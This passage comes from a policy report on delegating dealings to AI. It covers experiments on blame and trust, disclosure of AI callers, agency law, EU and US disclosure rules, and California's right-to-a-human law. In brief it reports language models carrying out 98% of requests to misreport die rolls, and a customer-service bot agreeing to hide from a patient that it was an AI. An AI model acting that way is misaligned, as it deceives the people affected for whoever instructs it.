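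This disapproval did not lead people to endorse harsher punishment. In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the Ultimatum Game, where rejection leaves both players with nothing. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model. The researchers suggest that such offers seemed unfair to the delegator. If so, people were still thinking about the delegator, and the AI did not completely shield that person.

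People who play the game seem harsher toward AI offers than people who only rate it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports that players in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues held out for higher offers when ChatGPT made them. In a 2025 experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, people were more likely to reject an unfair offer when it came from an AI than from a person, and felt worse about it. Players may punish an AI's offer in the moment without thinking others would approve.

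These reactions are the opposite of what Sanfey and colleagues found. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's offers benefited a real person, which gave players someone to punish. People may also expect more of AI than they did of computers in 2003. A language model can explain why an equal split is fair, so its stingy offer looks more like a choice. However, the AI in Borthakur's experiment was unsophisticated, so higher expectations cannot easily explain that result.

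### Paying to punish people who used AI

Some people will spend their own money to punish others for using AI. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, first had workers count emojis in five crowded grids, such as the frogs in a grid of frogs and broccoli. A worker who counted all five correctly earned a £1 bonus. Some worked without AI, and others could press a button to see the correct answer from Google's Gemini.

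The researchers then gave 491 other people in the UK 40p each. They could keep the money or spend it on destroying the bonus of a worker with a perfect score, paying 1p for every 5p destroyed. Nobody received the destroyed money. Each participant made 13 decisions, one about a worker who had no access to AI and the rest about workers who had looked up anywhere from none to all five of the answers. Sometimes the participant knew how many answers the worker had looked up from a record of button presses, and sometimes only from the worker's own report.

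| Answers the worker looked up | Share of bonus destroyed, recorded use | Share of bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Workers without access to AI lost about 10% of their bonus, so some participants destroyed money without provocation. When a worker used AI for all five answers, the loss rose by about 26 percentage points. The average participant paid about 7p to destroy 36p of that worker's bonus, but half destroyed 20p or less. Participants who often used language models increased the punishment less steeply as the worker's AI use rose.

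Workers who said they had used no AI lost slightly more of a £1 bonus than those whose record showed no use. The gap was statistically significant but less than 2p. Niszczota and Grützner think participants suspected the workers who claimed no use of lying. The design may also have encouraged suspicion, because workers had to report their AI use and participants saw claims of no use alongside other workers' admissions. By contrast, workers who admitted looking up every answer lost a little less than those whose record showed they had done so.

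This experiment concerns effort on a task, not treatment of a counterpart. Nobody had to deal with the AI, and the people who destroyed the bonuses hadn't lost anything because workers used it. They seem to have punished workers for earning a reward they considered undeserved, since those who thought AI users were lazier also destroyed more of their money.

The strength of a counterpart's complaint could depend on the interaction. An applicant who spends a week preparing for an interview that takes none of the manager's time may object that the manager is lazy and that the burden falls on her. A restaurant employee has less to object to when a customer's AI books a table, because the customer isn't claiming a reward for effort.

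### Whether delegators deserve suspicion

Counterparts may also worry that a delegator will use an AI to cheat them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found some grounds for this worry in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to report for them.

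| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Entered the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set the machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

Participants became less honest as the instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly so they don't have to see themselves as cheats, and that people can cheat more easily without seeing themselves that way when the machine works out the details. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers counted only the setting furthest towards accuracy as honest, and someone who moved the dial one notch may not have thought of it as cheating. But in a second experiment, the results were much the same among people who had chosen to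 delegate.

De Melo's participants divided lottery tickets more fairly when they programmed an agent, perhaps because they had to spell out every decision and could not use vague instructions to leave the unfairness to the machine. This isn't a complete explanation, because even people who wrote explicit rules in the die-roll experiment were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves.

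A delegator could also cheat through a human agent. When participants in a study by Köbis and colleagues wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked people. In a similar experiment on declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare 83% of the income on average and people to declare 85%.

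Human and AI agents differed much more in their willingness to cheat. Without extra warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though they earned more by complying. The most reliable way to make the models more honest was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, which a dishonest user has no reason to do. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

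Of the 390 people who wrote instructions about the die rolls, 55 asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. By a rough calculation, if a model complies 98% of the time, about 14% of delegators would get an agent that cheats fully for them, compared with 4% to 6% if the same share asked human agents. A counterpart therefore has reason to check an AI delegate's claims more carefully than a person's, especially when the claims benefit the delegator and are hard to verify, such as a seller's claim that a car has never been in an accident.

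About three quarters of those who wrote instructions asked for honest reports, so it would be unreasonable to assume that most delegators are dishonest. Lying about a die roll also took money only from the researchers, and people might hesitate more before having an AI lie to a buyer. A buyer can still check a seller's claims, for example by asking to see the car's service history, without resenting the seller or treating them as a cheat.

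The experiments with vague instructions weaken a common excuse, in which a seller whose AI lied about the car might say, "I only told it to get the best price." On Strawson's account, ignorance excuses someone when it shows that he meant no harm. But a seller who gave vague instructions to avoid knowing what the AI said was at best indifferent to whether the buyer got the truth.

### When delegation shields and when it inflames

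Delegation is most likely to protect people from blame when a failure looks like an honest mistake. In Feier's experiment, delegators gained nothing from the machine's errors, they knew how often it went wrong, and nobody expected their personal attention. Similarly, if a customer's AI misunderstands a shop's opening hours, the shopkeeper may be annoyed about the wasted call, but she has no reason to think the customer wanted to waste her time.

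The protection should weaken when the delegator profits from the mistake. If a lender's AI charges a late fee that a borrower doesn't owe, the lender gets the money, and the borrower may well doubt that the charge was an accident. Repetition should also weaken the protection, because the lender can say it did not know about the first wrong charge, but not about the fifth if the borrower complained after each one. The experiments described here measured reactions to decisions in simple games, so they provide little evidence of how quickly repeated mistakes weaken the protection.

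Delegation can cause resentment even without a mistake if the counterpart expected the delegator's own attention, as Ben did from Anna. An AI-written apology from a shop that sent the wrong shoes would probably not bother him, since he never expected the owner to think about him personally. Delegators can reduce this resentment by giving a reason that counterparts accept. If an AI tells a shop worker that it is calling for someone who cannot speak clearly on the phone, the worker has little reason to think that person is lazy.

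Someone else may be blamed even when the delegator is not. Feier and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's idea of moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for a machine's failures although they had little control over it. If an employee takes over from the lender's AI the day after the funeral, the borrower will probably complain to him about the five calls it made the day before, because he is the first person she has been able to tell. He did not write the AI's instructions or decide to use it.

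## Disclosure: whether the counterpart must be told

A borrower who thinks she is talking to an employee cannot resent or excuse the lender for using an AI, or decide to save her story for someone who might be moved by it. Telling her would give her those options, but delegators have a reason not to tell her, because people often buy less and trust less once they know they are dealing with an AI.

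### Why concealment needs a reason

People choose what to say, promise and feel partly based on who they think they are dealing with. A delegator that conceals its use of AI takes away some of this choice, which needs a justification. Without a justification, the delegator has a duty to disclose.

There is good evidence for the claim about how people choose. Borrowers at the Chinese lender kept promises to human callers much more often than promises to the AI, and the man who gambled would tell an AI what he could not tell a person. But people also adjust to facts they have no right to know. A borrower might talk more freely to a caller who has been divorced, but he doesn't have to tell her about his divorce. She knows that she doesn't know his marital history and can take that into account, whereas if she hears a human voice, she assumes a human is listening and doesn't think to ask.

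Being able to ask whether the other side is an AI makes up for not being told only if the AI sounds like a machine and answers truthfully. Some developers work to keep the counterpart from becoming suspicious enough to ask. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a synthetic voice from the startup Sesame AI that is designed to imitate breathing, chuckles and stumbles over words. It also describes a test by *Wired* in which a customer service bot from Bland AI agreed to hide from a dermatology patient that it was an AI.

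Some delegators have a justification for not disclosing the AI. Police may conceal an AI that investigates fraud, and people can agree in advance to take part in a study without knowing which partners are human. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Californian committee that bots might one day help whistleblowers publish information anonymously. Higher sales are a poor justification when they depend on customers mistaking the AI for a person, because the delegator is then using the harm to justify itself.

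Hiding AI use is harder to judge when the motive is kindness. People who wrote about their troubles felt more heard by AI replies labeled as human-written, so a doctor might hide the AI's role in writing a message to comfort a patient. The patient does benefit, but by wrongly believing that someone thought about her, and the doctor has decided for her that the comfort is worth the false belief.

### An email, a bargain and a voice

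Whether a sender must disclose using AI depends on which of the recipient's beliefs the AI has made false. If a manager writes an email, has an AI improve the grammar, and reads the result before sending it, the recipient correctly believes that the manager decided what to say and stands behind it. Not knowing about the AI deprives him of no choice that matters, so the manager has no duty to mention it. Anna's apology to Ben is different if the AI also worked out what she had done wrong, because Ben would forgive her partly for having thought about it. A label saying only that she used AI would not be enough, because it would not tell Ben that the AI had done that thinking.

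Disclosure is a different problem when an AI bargains for a freelance designer, because negotiators are allowed to keep secrets. She does not have to reveal the lowest fee she would accept, so she might think she does not have to disclose the AI either. Hiding it could well get her a better fee, since players in the games with ChatGPT who could not tell whether they faced an AI treated it about as well as a person. She might also argue that the client loses only a discount he had no right to.

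If a designer has an AI negotiate her fee without telling the client, he still knows that she is hiding the lowest fee she would accept, but he doesn't know that he isn't talking to her. He may explain that his firm is short of money, hoping for sympathy, or accept a higher fee to start a good working relationship, and he would be directing both at software. The designer therefore owes him a brief statement that an AI is negotiating for her, but she doesn't have to disclose the AI's instructions.

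The duty to disclose is strongest when someone mistakes an AI voice for a person, as the borrower did with "Sam". Her belief is false, the lender caused it, and she may act on it by confiding in Sam or making promises she would not have made to a machine. It makes little difference whether Sam ever claims to be human, because the name and the voice already give that impression.

### What honesty costs

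The largest penalty for disclosure comes from a study of sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a call from a human or an AI. The calls were highly structured, and the AI was much simpler than a current voice agent. When the AI did not disclose that it was an AI, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

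Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the machine was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The Chinese borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI than on a person, but they had a debt to deal with. Someone who gets an unwanted sales call may welcome a reason to end it.

People also lose trust in those who admit using AI for their own work. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted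 graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. People who often used AI themselves also lost trust.

In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and then to read a letter from its managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Another experiment with the same design confirmed the pattern. Those who saw the disclosure also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and thought him less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first sense that something is unusual, which then makes them doubt his commitment and authenticity, but they did not vary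 these beliefs separately, so they cannot establish the order.

In the dismissal experiment, readers who saw no disclosure had no reason to think of AI, while readers who saw one learned both that the director had used AI and that he was open about it. The experiment therefore can't show that people punish honesty, although this research may give that impression. Separating the two effects requires people who learn about the AI in some other way.

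### Admission and exposure

In Schilke and Reimann's earlier experiments, trust fell most steeply when someone else revealed the AI use. In preliminary results from 60 people, reported in Choi and Zo's (2026) *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses*, participants also lost more trust and felt more betrayed when other people revealed the AI than when the system itself did. So people seem to penalise AI use less when those responsible admit it than when someone else reveals it, but they still penalise it.

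If a delegator would lose *a* in trust by admitting it uses AI and *e* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *q*, then hiding the AI loses *qe* on average. A delegator that cares only about trust would therefore hide the AI whenever *q* is less than *a*/*e*. For example, if a firm would lose 18% of its customers' trust by admitting it and 30% by being exposed, it keeps more trust on average by hiding the AI when the chance of exposure is below 60%. As AI voices improve, fewer counterparts will detect them, so self-interest will become a weaker reason to be honest.

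The penalty for disclosing AI use is an argument for requiring everyone to disclose it. A lender that discloses voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't, but if every lender has to disclose, none gains by hiding it. Schilke and Reimann add that a mandatory rule needs strict enforcement, since otherwise it burdens only those who obey it.

Concealment can also harm people who never delegate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted writing less when they believed that only some of it came from AI. If AI callers often hide what they are, borrowers may also doubt a polite human employee.

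### Timing and wording

Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less when disclosure came late or when the customer had earlier experience with AI. Late disclosure is a poor solution for the customer. If the company tells her after the conversation but before she signs, she can still refuse the loan, but she can't take back what she has said about her finances. If it tells her after she signs, she can no longer refuse the loan either.

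Softer wording did not help in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but the amount of detail may matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with different statements about AI, and detailed statements lowered trust but a one-line statement did not. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and reading news is different from negotiating. Still, a short statement is usually all a counterpart needs at the start of a call, provided she can ask for more.

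Disclosure seems to do little harm when it tells people nothing new. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that a permanent banner identifying a chatbot as AI made no detectable difference to how people saw it, presumably because they already knew. Disclosure may even help when people are suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written them unless there was a disclosure, which ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. Schilke and Reimann's participants, however, lost trust after disclosure whether or not they already suspected AI. In advertising, disclosure has had both positive and negative effects, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026).

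Schilke and Reimann are unsure whether the penalty will last, but suggest that it may shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work. That is plausible, since 54 of the 130 people they interviewed did not object to a manager who told them she used ChatGPT to shortlist applicants. Nobody has yet followed the same people long enough to find out.

### If the penalty is prejudice

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a bias against machines, because the AI sold as well as good employees until customers knew it was an AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews a similar result in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned that an AI had written them. If people judge AI more harshly for no good reason, a delegator might claim the right to protect itself by not disclosing its use of AI.

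People are sometimes justified in hiding a fact to avoid prejudice. A Black homeowner who takes down her family photographs before a valuation does nothing wrong, because the valuer should not take her race into account. A company that hides its use of an AI sales agent has a weaker justification. It chose to use the AI and could use a person instead, and prejudice against AI agents does not lower anyone's standing in society.

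It is also unclear how much of the reaction was prejudice. The experiment measured how much the AI sold, and an agent that is good at selling loans may still be bad at telling customers whether they need one. Customers who ended the call early may have been protecting themselves from a persuasive system that doesn't get tired. Others may have wanted to talk to a person, which doesn't require a mistaken belief about the AI's ability.

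Prejudice against AI weakens the duty to disclose when the counterpart cares only about the quality of what she gets. If an AI has checked a timetable correctly, a traveller who would distrust the answer because of its source gains little from knowing the source. But when the counterpart is herself speaking and making promises, she is entitled to decide whom she speaks and promises to, even if she is prejudiced. A company that thinks she underestimates its AI can tell her what it can do, such as approve a longer repayment period on the spot.

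The hardest case is a disabled customer who relies on an AI to phone shops, because a shop worker who hangs up on the AI leaves her unable to reach the shop by phone. She has no duty to explain her disability, and the AI can say that it is an AI without saying why she uses it. Even so, a uniform duty to disclose burdens her more than it burdens anyone else, because other people react badly to something she needs.

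### Undisclosed principals

English and American agency law has long allowed one kind of hidden delegation. Suppose a developer sends a friend to buy a field, and the friend signs the contract in his own name without mentioning her. Under the undisclosed-principal rule, the developer, who is the principal, can enforce the contract against the seller if she had authorised the friend to make it, even if the seller had never heard of her. The seller can also enforce it against her once he learns about her.

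The contract can exclude the rule, and the rule does not apply where the other party's identity matters, as when someone commissions a portrait from a particular painter. In *Said v Butt*, an English case from 1920, a man who had fallen out with a theatre's management had a friend buy him a ticket for a first night, knowing that the theatre would not sell him one. The court held that he had no contract with the theatre. But in *Dyster v Randall* (1926), a buyer whom the seller distrusted bought land through an intermediary and was able to enforce the contract, because the court thought the buyer's identity made no difference to that sale.

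A contract may not hold if the agent lied about acting for someone else. In *Archer v Stone* (1898), the seller asked whether the agent was buying for a certain person, the agent falsely said no, and the court refused to enforce the sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* similarly lets the other party cancel if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and either the agent or the principal had notice that the other party would not have dealt with the principal.

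The example of a developer who buys a field through a friend to conceal his identity supports using an undisclosed AI less than a delegator might argue. The seller is wrong about who will end up owning the field, but he knows he is talking to a person, and he can judge that person's manner and hold him to his word. With an undisclosed AI delegate, the mistake is usually the reverse. A borrower knows that she is dealing with the lender but doesn't realize that no person is talking to her.

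The seller also has a protection that the borrower lacks: he can always sue the person he dealt with, because an agent who hides his principal is personally liable on the contract. An AI has no money and cannot be sued. If a counterpart knows neither that the caller is an AI nor whom it acts for, she may have nobody against whom she can enforce the contract.

The principle that concealment need not cancel the deal does carry over. A client who discovers that an AI negotiated the designer's fee still gets the design and still owes the fee, and it would be odd if either party could escape the deal because an AI had negotiated it. The exceptions also carry over as moral limits. A delegator must not have its AI deny being an AI when asked, and must not secretly use one where the counterpart has bargained for a particular person's attention, as a therapist's client has.

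### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers are those who develop a system, or have one developed, and supply it or put it into use under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A grace period that ran until 2 December covered only the marking of AI-generated content in older systems, so it did not delay the disclosure duty for providers of AI callers.

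The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain what this means for delegates. On the phone, the AI should say what it is at the beginning. A distinctive tone or calling itself an "assistant" is not enough. It must also answer truthfully when someone asks. Conversations about complaints or financial advice are likely to need reminders along the way. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this to cases where there is almost no doubt.

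According to the European Commission's guidelines, an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates must also disclose the person it acts for. This is stricter than the undisclosed-principal rule and would stop a buyer from using an AI as the developer used her friend. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself mentions only the system's artificial nature, so the Court of Justice might disagree.

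American states have narrower laws. California's 2018 bot law applies only to people who use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so influence a sale or a vote. Utah's 2024 law, narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose its AI when a consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those that combine sensitive personal data with medical or financial advice. Maine's 2025 law requires a clear notice whenever a business's chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

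| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Does it cover a customer's AI that phones a shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The AI's provider | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Yes |
| California, 2018 | Anyone using a bot online | Intent to deceive in order to influence a sale or vote | Probably not, because it concerns online communication |
| Utah, 2024 and 2025 | Businesses and licensed professionals | A clear question from a consumer, or a high-risk professional interaction | No |
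| Maine, 2025 | Anyone trading with a consumer | A reasonable consumer could take the AI for a human | No |

The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers from businesses, so neither gives a shop worker the right to know that a customer has sent an AI. European law does cover her, because it makes the company that supplies the assistant responsible for disclosing that it is an AI. The law exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but only from the duties of users.

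Utah's reliance on people asking is a weakness, because those who most need to know suspect nothing. California's test of intent has a similar effect, since a company can say it used a human-sounding voice only to be pleasant. AB 410, a California bill introduced in March 2025, proposed to drop that test and require disclosure from any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for a human. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, objected that a duty covering harmless bots would serve no significant interest and violate the constitutional right to free speech. The California Assembly Committee thought both points debatable. In its view, people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine in virtually any setting where they might mistake it for a person, and courts routinely uphold disclosure rules that leave speakers free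 to say what they like.

Neither the European nor the Californian approach clearly requires disclosure when an employee repeats an AI's words from an earpiece. AB 410 would have exempted bots with some human oversight, and Article 50 does not apply when an employee uses AI to help him talk to customers. The Commission warns providers not to use the possibility of human review to avoid the duty to disclose, and expects a person to have properly reviewed what the AI wrote before sending it. An employee who repeats the AI's words as he hears them has no time to review them, but the borrower is talking to a human being, so the lender could plausibly claim that it has nothing to disclose.

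## Access to a human: exit options and legal rights

A borrower who learns that she is talking to a lender's AI may want to talk to a person instead. Unless the law gives her that right, the lender decides whether she can. A "right to a human" can mean a right to speak to a person, to have a person make the decision, or to have a person review an AI's decision.

### Speaking, deciding and reviewing

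A right to speak to a human addresses the complaint that people are stuck dealing with an AI and can't reach a person. If a lender's AI keeps demanding a payment that a borrower's bank has already sent, the borrower needs to reach someone who can trace the money, but she may not care whether a person or an AI decides on repayment plans.

A right to have a human decide addresses a person's complaint that nobody has considered her, and so gives the recognition argument legal form. The human who decides need not talk to her. For example, an employer could satisfy the right by having a manager read the transcripts of AI interviews and choose whom to hire without meeting the applicants.

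A right to human review addresses the complaint that mistakes cannot be corrected. The AI still makes most decisions, and a person reviews any that someone disputes.

| Right | Complaint it answers | A law that grants some form of it |
|---|---|---|
| To speak to a human | I can't get away from the AI | California's AB 1609; Directive (EU) 2023/2673 |
| To have a human decide | Nobody considered me | GDPR Article 22, with exceptions |
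| To have a human review | Nobody can correct the mistake | GDPR Article 22, where an exception applies |

Having one of these rights does not guarantee the others. A borrower might within two minutes reach an employee who can't change anything, or get a review from someone who never speaks to her.

### Replacing the interviewer but not the decision-maker

Jabarian and Henkel tested what happens when an AI conducts job interviews but humans still make the hiring decisions. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of the eligible applications to an AI interviewer, 20% to a human one, and 20% to a choice between the two.

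The AI, called Anna, used a large language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Recruiters then reviewed every interview, whether Anna or a human had conducted it, along with the applicant's score on a standard test.

Of every 1,000 applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 87 got a job offer, 56 started work and 46 were still there a month later. The figures for the AI interviewer were 97, 66 and 54. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse.

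The AI covered more topics per interview (6.8 compared with 5.5), and human recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so some of the extra offers could reflect their opinion of the AI. But that opinion would not explain why more of the people they hired stayed for a month. According to a 2026 revision of the paper, the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. PSG had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

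Applicants rated AI and human interviews as about equally fair, and were about equally likely to recommend the company afterwards (8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one). They found the AI less natural, but only 3.3% felt it had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% for human recruiters. These ratings may be too favourable to both kinds of interview, because only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who had given up in annoyance probably ignored it.

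In the interview transcripts, the applicant refused to continue in 5% of AI interviews, and the AI broke down in another 7%. Although the AI did better on average, a quick way to reach a recruiter would have helped in about one in eight AI interviews.

### What the choice of interviewer tells an employer

When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a human recruiter, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This doesn't clearly show that they preferred AI interviews, because the AI was available at any time, even right after they received the invitation, whereas they had to wait for a recruiter. The AI also called applicants who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked, and then asked them to decide.

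Convenience probably explains only part of applicants' preference for the AI interviewer. When recruiters at a recruitment centre asked walk-in applicants in person which interviewer they wanted, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that the researchers also think applicants may have expected the AI to be more objective. Among survey respondents who thought AI would harm them at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer.

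By contrast, most participants in the first study by Claudy and colleagues preferred a human. The AI in that study decided whom to hire, while PSG's only asked the questions. Applicants may therefore mind an AI interviewer much less than an AI decision-maker. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study used imaginary jobs and the other used real ones in a different country.

An applicant's choice of interviewer can also reveal something about their ability. At PSG, applicants who chose the AI later scored 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, and those who chose a human scored 3.37. An employer who noticed this could treat a request for the AI as a sign of weak English, but it would be a faint sign because most people chose the AI. The average score of everyone who chose would be about 3.19, so the employer would lower its estimate of an applicant's score by only 0.05 if they picked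 the AI, and raise it by 0.18 if they picked a human. The difference also became weaker when Jabarian and Henkel compared people who had chosen an interviewer with people assigned to the same kind.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a paper in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi use the experiment to model what employers would do with this information. The results depend on who takes the choice into account.

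- If the employer ignores it, applicants gain from being able to pick the interviewer who suits them, and the employer hires more people who are a poor match.
- If the employer uses it and applicants don't know, the employer hires more accurately. Strong applicants benefit and weak ones lose.
- If everyone knows, strong applicants and employers gain slightly, and weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

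These are a model's predictions, not outcomes observed in PSG's hiring. They show why an option that looks generous might leave some people worse off.

Chicago Booth suggests that policy may need to limit how employers use such data or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Random assignment would stop employers from inferring anything from an applicant's choice of interviewer, but applicants could no longer choose a human. It seems better to keep the choice and hide it from the people making the hiring decision. PSG came close to this for remote applicants, because its recruiters could see who had conducted an interview but not whether the applicant had chosen that interviewer. According to the model, employers would gain by looking at applicants' choices, so a promise not to look would need outside enforcement.

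### Interviews with nobody there

In an asynchronous interview, applicants record answers to fixed questions and nobody, human or AI, responds. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested this format in an experiment with 3,296 people who applied for real technology jobs in the United States in 2024. Some were invited to record their answers, and 94 were invited to a live video call with a human interviewer. A control group only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested.

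In the control group, 85% clicked the link. Of those invited to a live call, 68% took part, compared with 40% of those asked to record themselves. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. The employer also lost many of its best-qualified applicants, so asking for a recording did not just discourage people who had little chance.

Avery and colleagues also told applicants whether an AI or the hiring team would assess the recording. Completion was 3 points lower when applicants were told it would be an AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The format affected completion much more than the assessor did, and the promise of a human decision did not make up for having nobody to talk to.

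A second experiment with 606 people in similar occupations helps explain why. Those who imagined an invitation to record themselves rated the process 6.64 out of 10 for fairness, compared with 7.84 among those who imagined a live call. They also thought the employer had invited more of the applicants (35%, compared with 21% for a live call), and so expected more competition. After accounting for these and other beliefs, the format no longer had a detectable effect on how likely people said they were to complete the interview. Some participants apparently saw the recorded interview as a weak sign of the employer's interest in them because it requires almost nothing of the employer.

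This experiment is compatible with Jabarian and Henkel's, because their AI asked follow-up questions and let applicants ask their own, whereas the recording platform did neither. Applicants may find an AI that responds much more acceptable than a platform that only records them, but the jobs and countries also differed, and no experiment has yet compared the two formats directly.

Applicants may also leave before an interview if they think an AI controls who gets one. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which about a quarter fewer took part when told that AI would match them with employers than when told that people would, or told nothing about the matching. Leaving an application requires no legal right, but leaving is little help to an applicant who needs the job or a borrower who already owes the money.

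### California's AB 1609

California's governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026). The final text applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026).

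Besides disclosure, the Act requires these companies to give customers a simple way to ask for a human on every platform where they offer customer service. A menu option or a spoken request is enough. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific time within one business day when a person will call. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour. Once a customer has reached a person, the company must also try to limit any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

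The duty applies during the company's regular business hours, which the Act describes as ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven. It doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a company doesn't have to add a channel it didn't offer on 1 January 2027. A company with no phone line on that date can go without one, provided customers can promptly reach a person some other way. This gives companies a small incentive to close their phone lines before then.

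The Act exempts hospitals for nearly everything they do, including appointments and billing. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for business customers, telephone and water services that comply with the state regulator's rules, and services with a free version that users can pay to upgrade. It excuses companies when emergencies or unforeseen circumstances beyond their control prevent them from complying.

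Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act; customers cannot sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The Act doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting counts as a separate violation. If each does, failing 1,000 customers could cost a company almost $10 million. If a whole faulty system counts as only one violation, the penalty would be trivial for a company of this size.

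The Act would help few of the people in this report's main examples. It doesn't cover job applicants, because they are not customers, and a shop with an AI receptionist is far too small for it to apply. It could cover a large lender, but it defines customer service by its connection with "the sale and delivery of goods and services", and it is uncertain whether that includes asking for a late payment. The California Association of Collectors opposed the bill, so collectors may have thought the definition could include them.

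Another new law prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). That law requires a person to take part in the decision, whereas AB 1609 only requires a person to answer the phone.

### The dispute over AB 1609

*AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's June draft, says of AI chatbots that "everybody hates them". In a statement included in the analysis, the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, argued that chatbots often fail to understand complicated problems, repeat scripted answers and cut people off. The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. Unions supporting it complained that companies use chatbots to replace qualified staff,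 and warned that someone who can't reach a pharmacist or health professional could be harmed. Because the bill exempts hospitals, it doesn't cover much of what worried these unions.

The unions also have an interest in keeping call-centre jobs, which is separate from protecting customers. Their complaint about service could still be right, but a law written only for customers might let a company offer no human staff if its AI reliably solved customers' problems.

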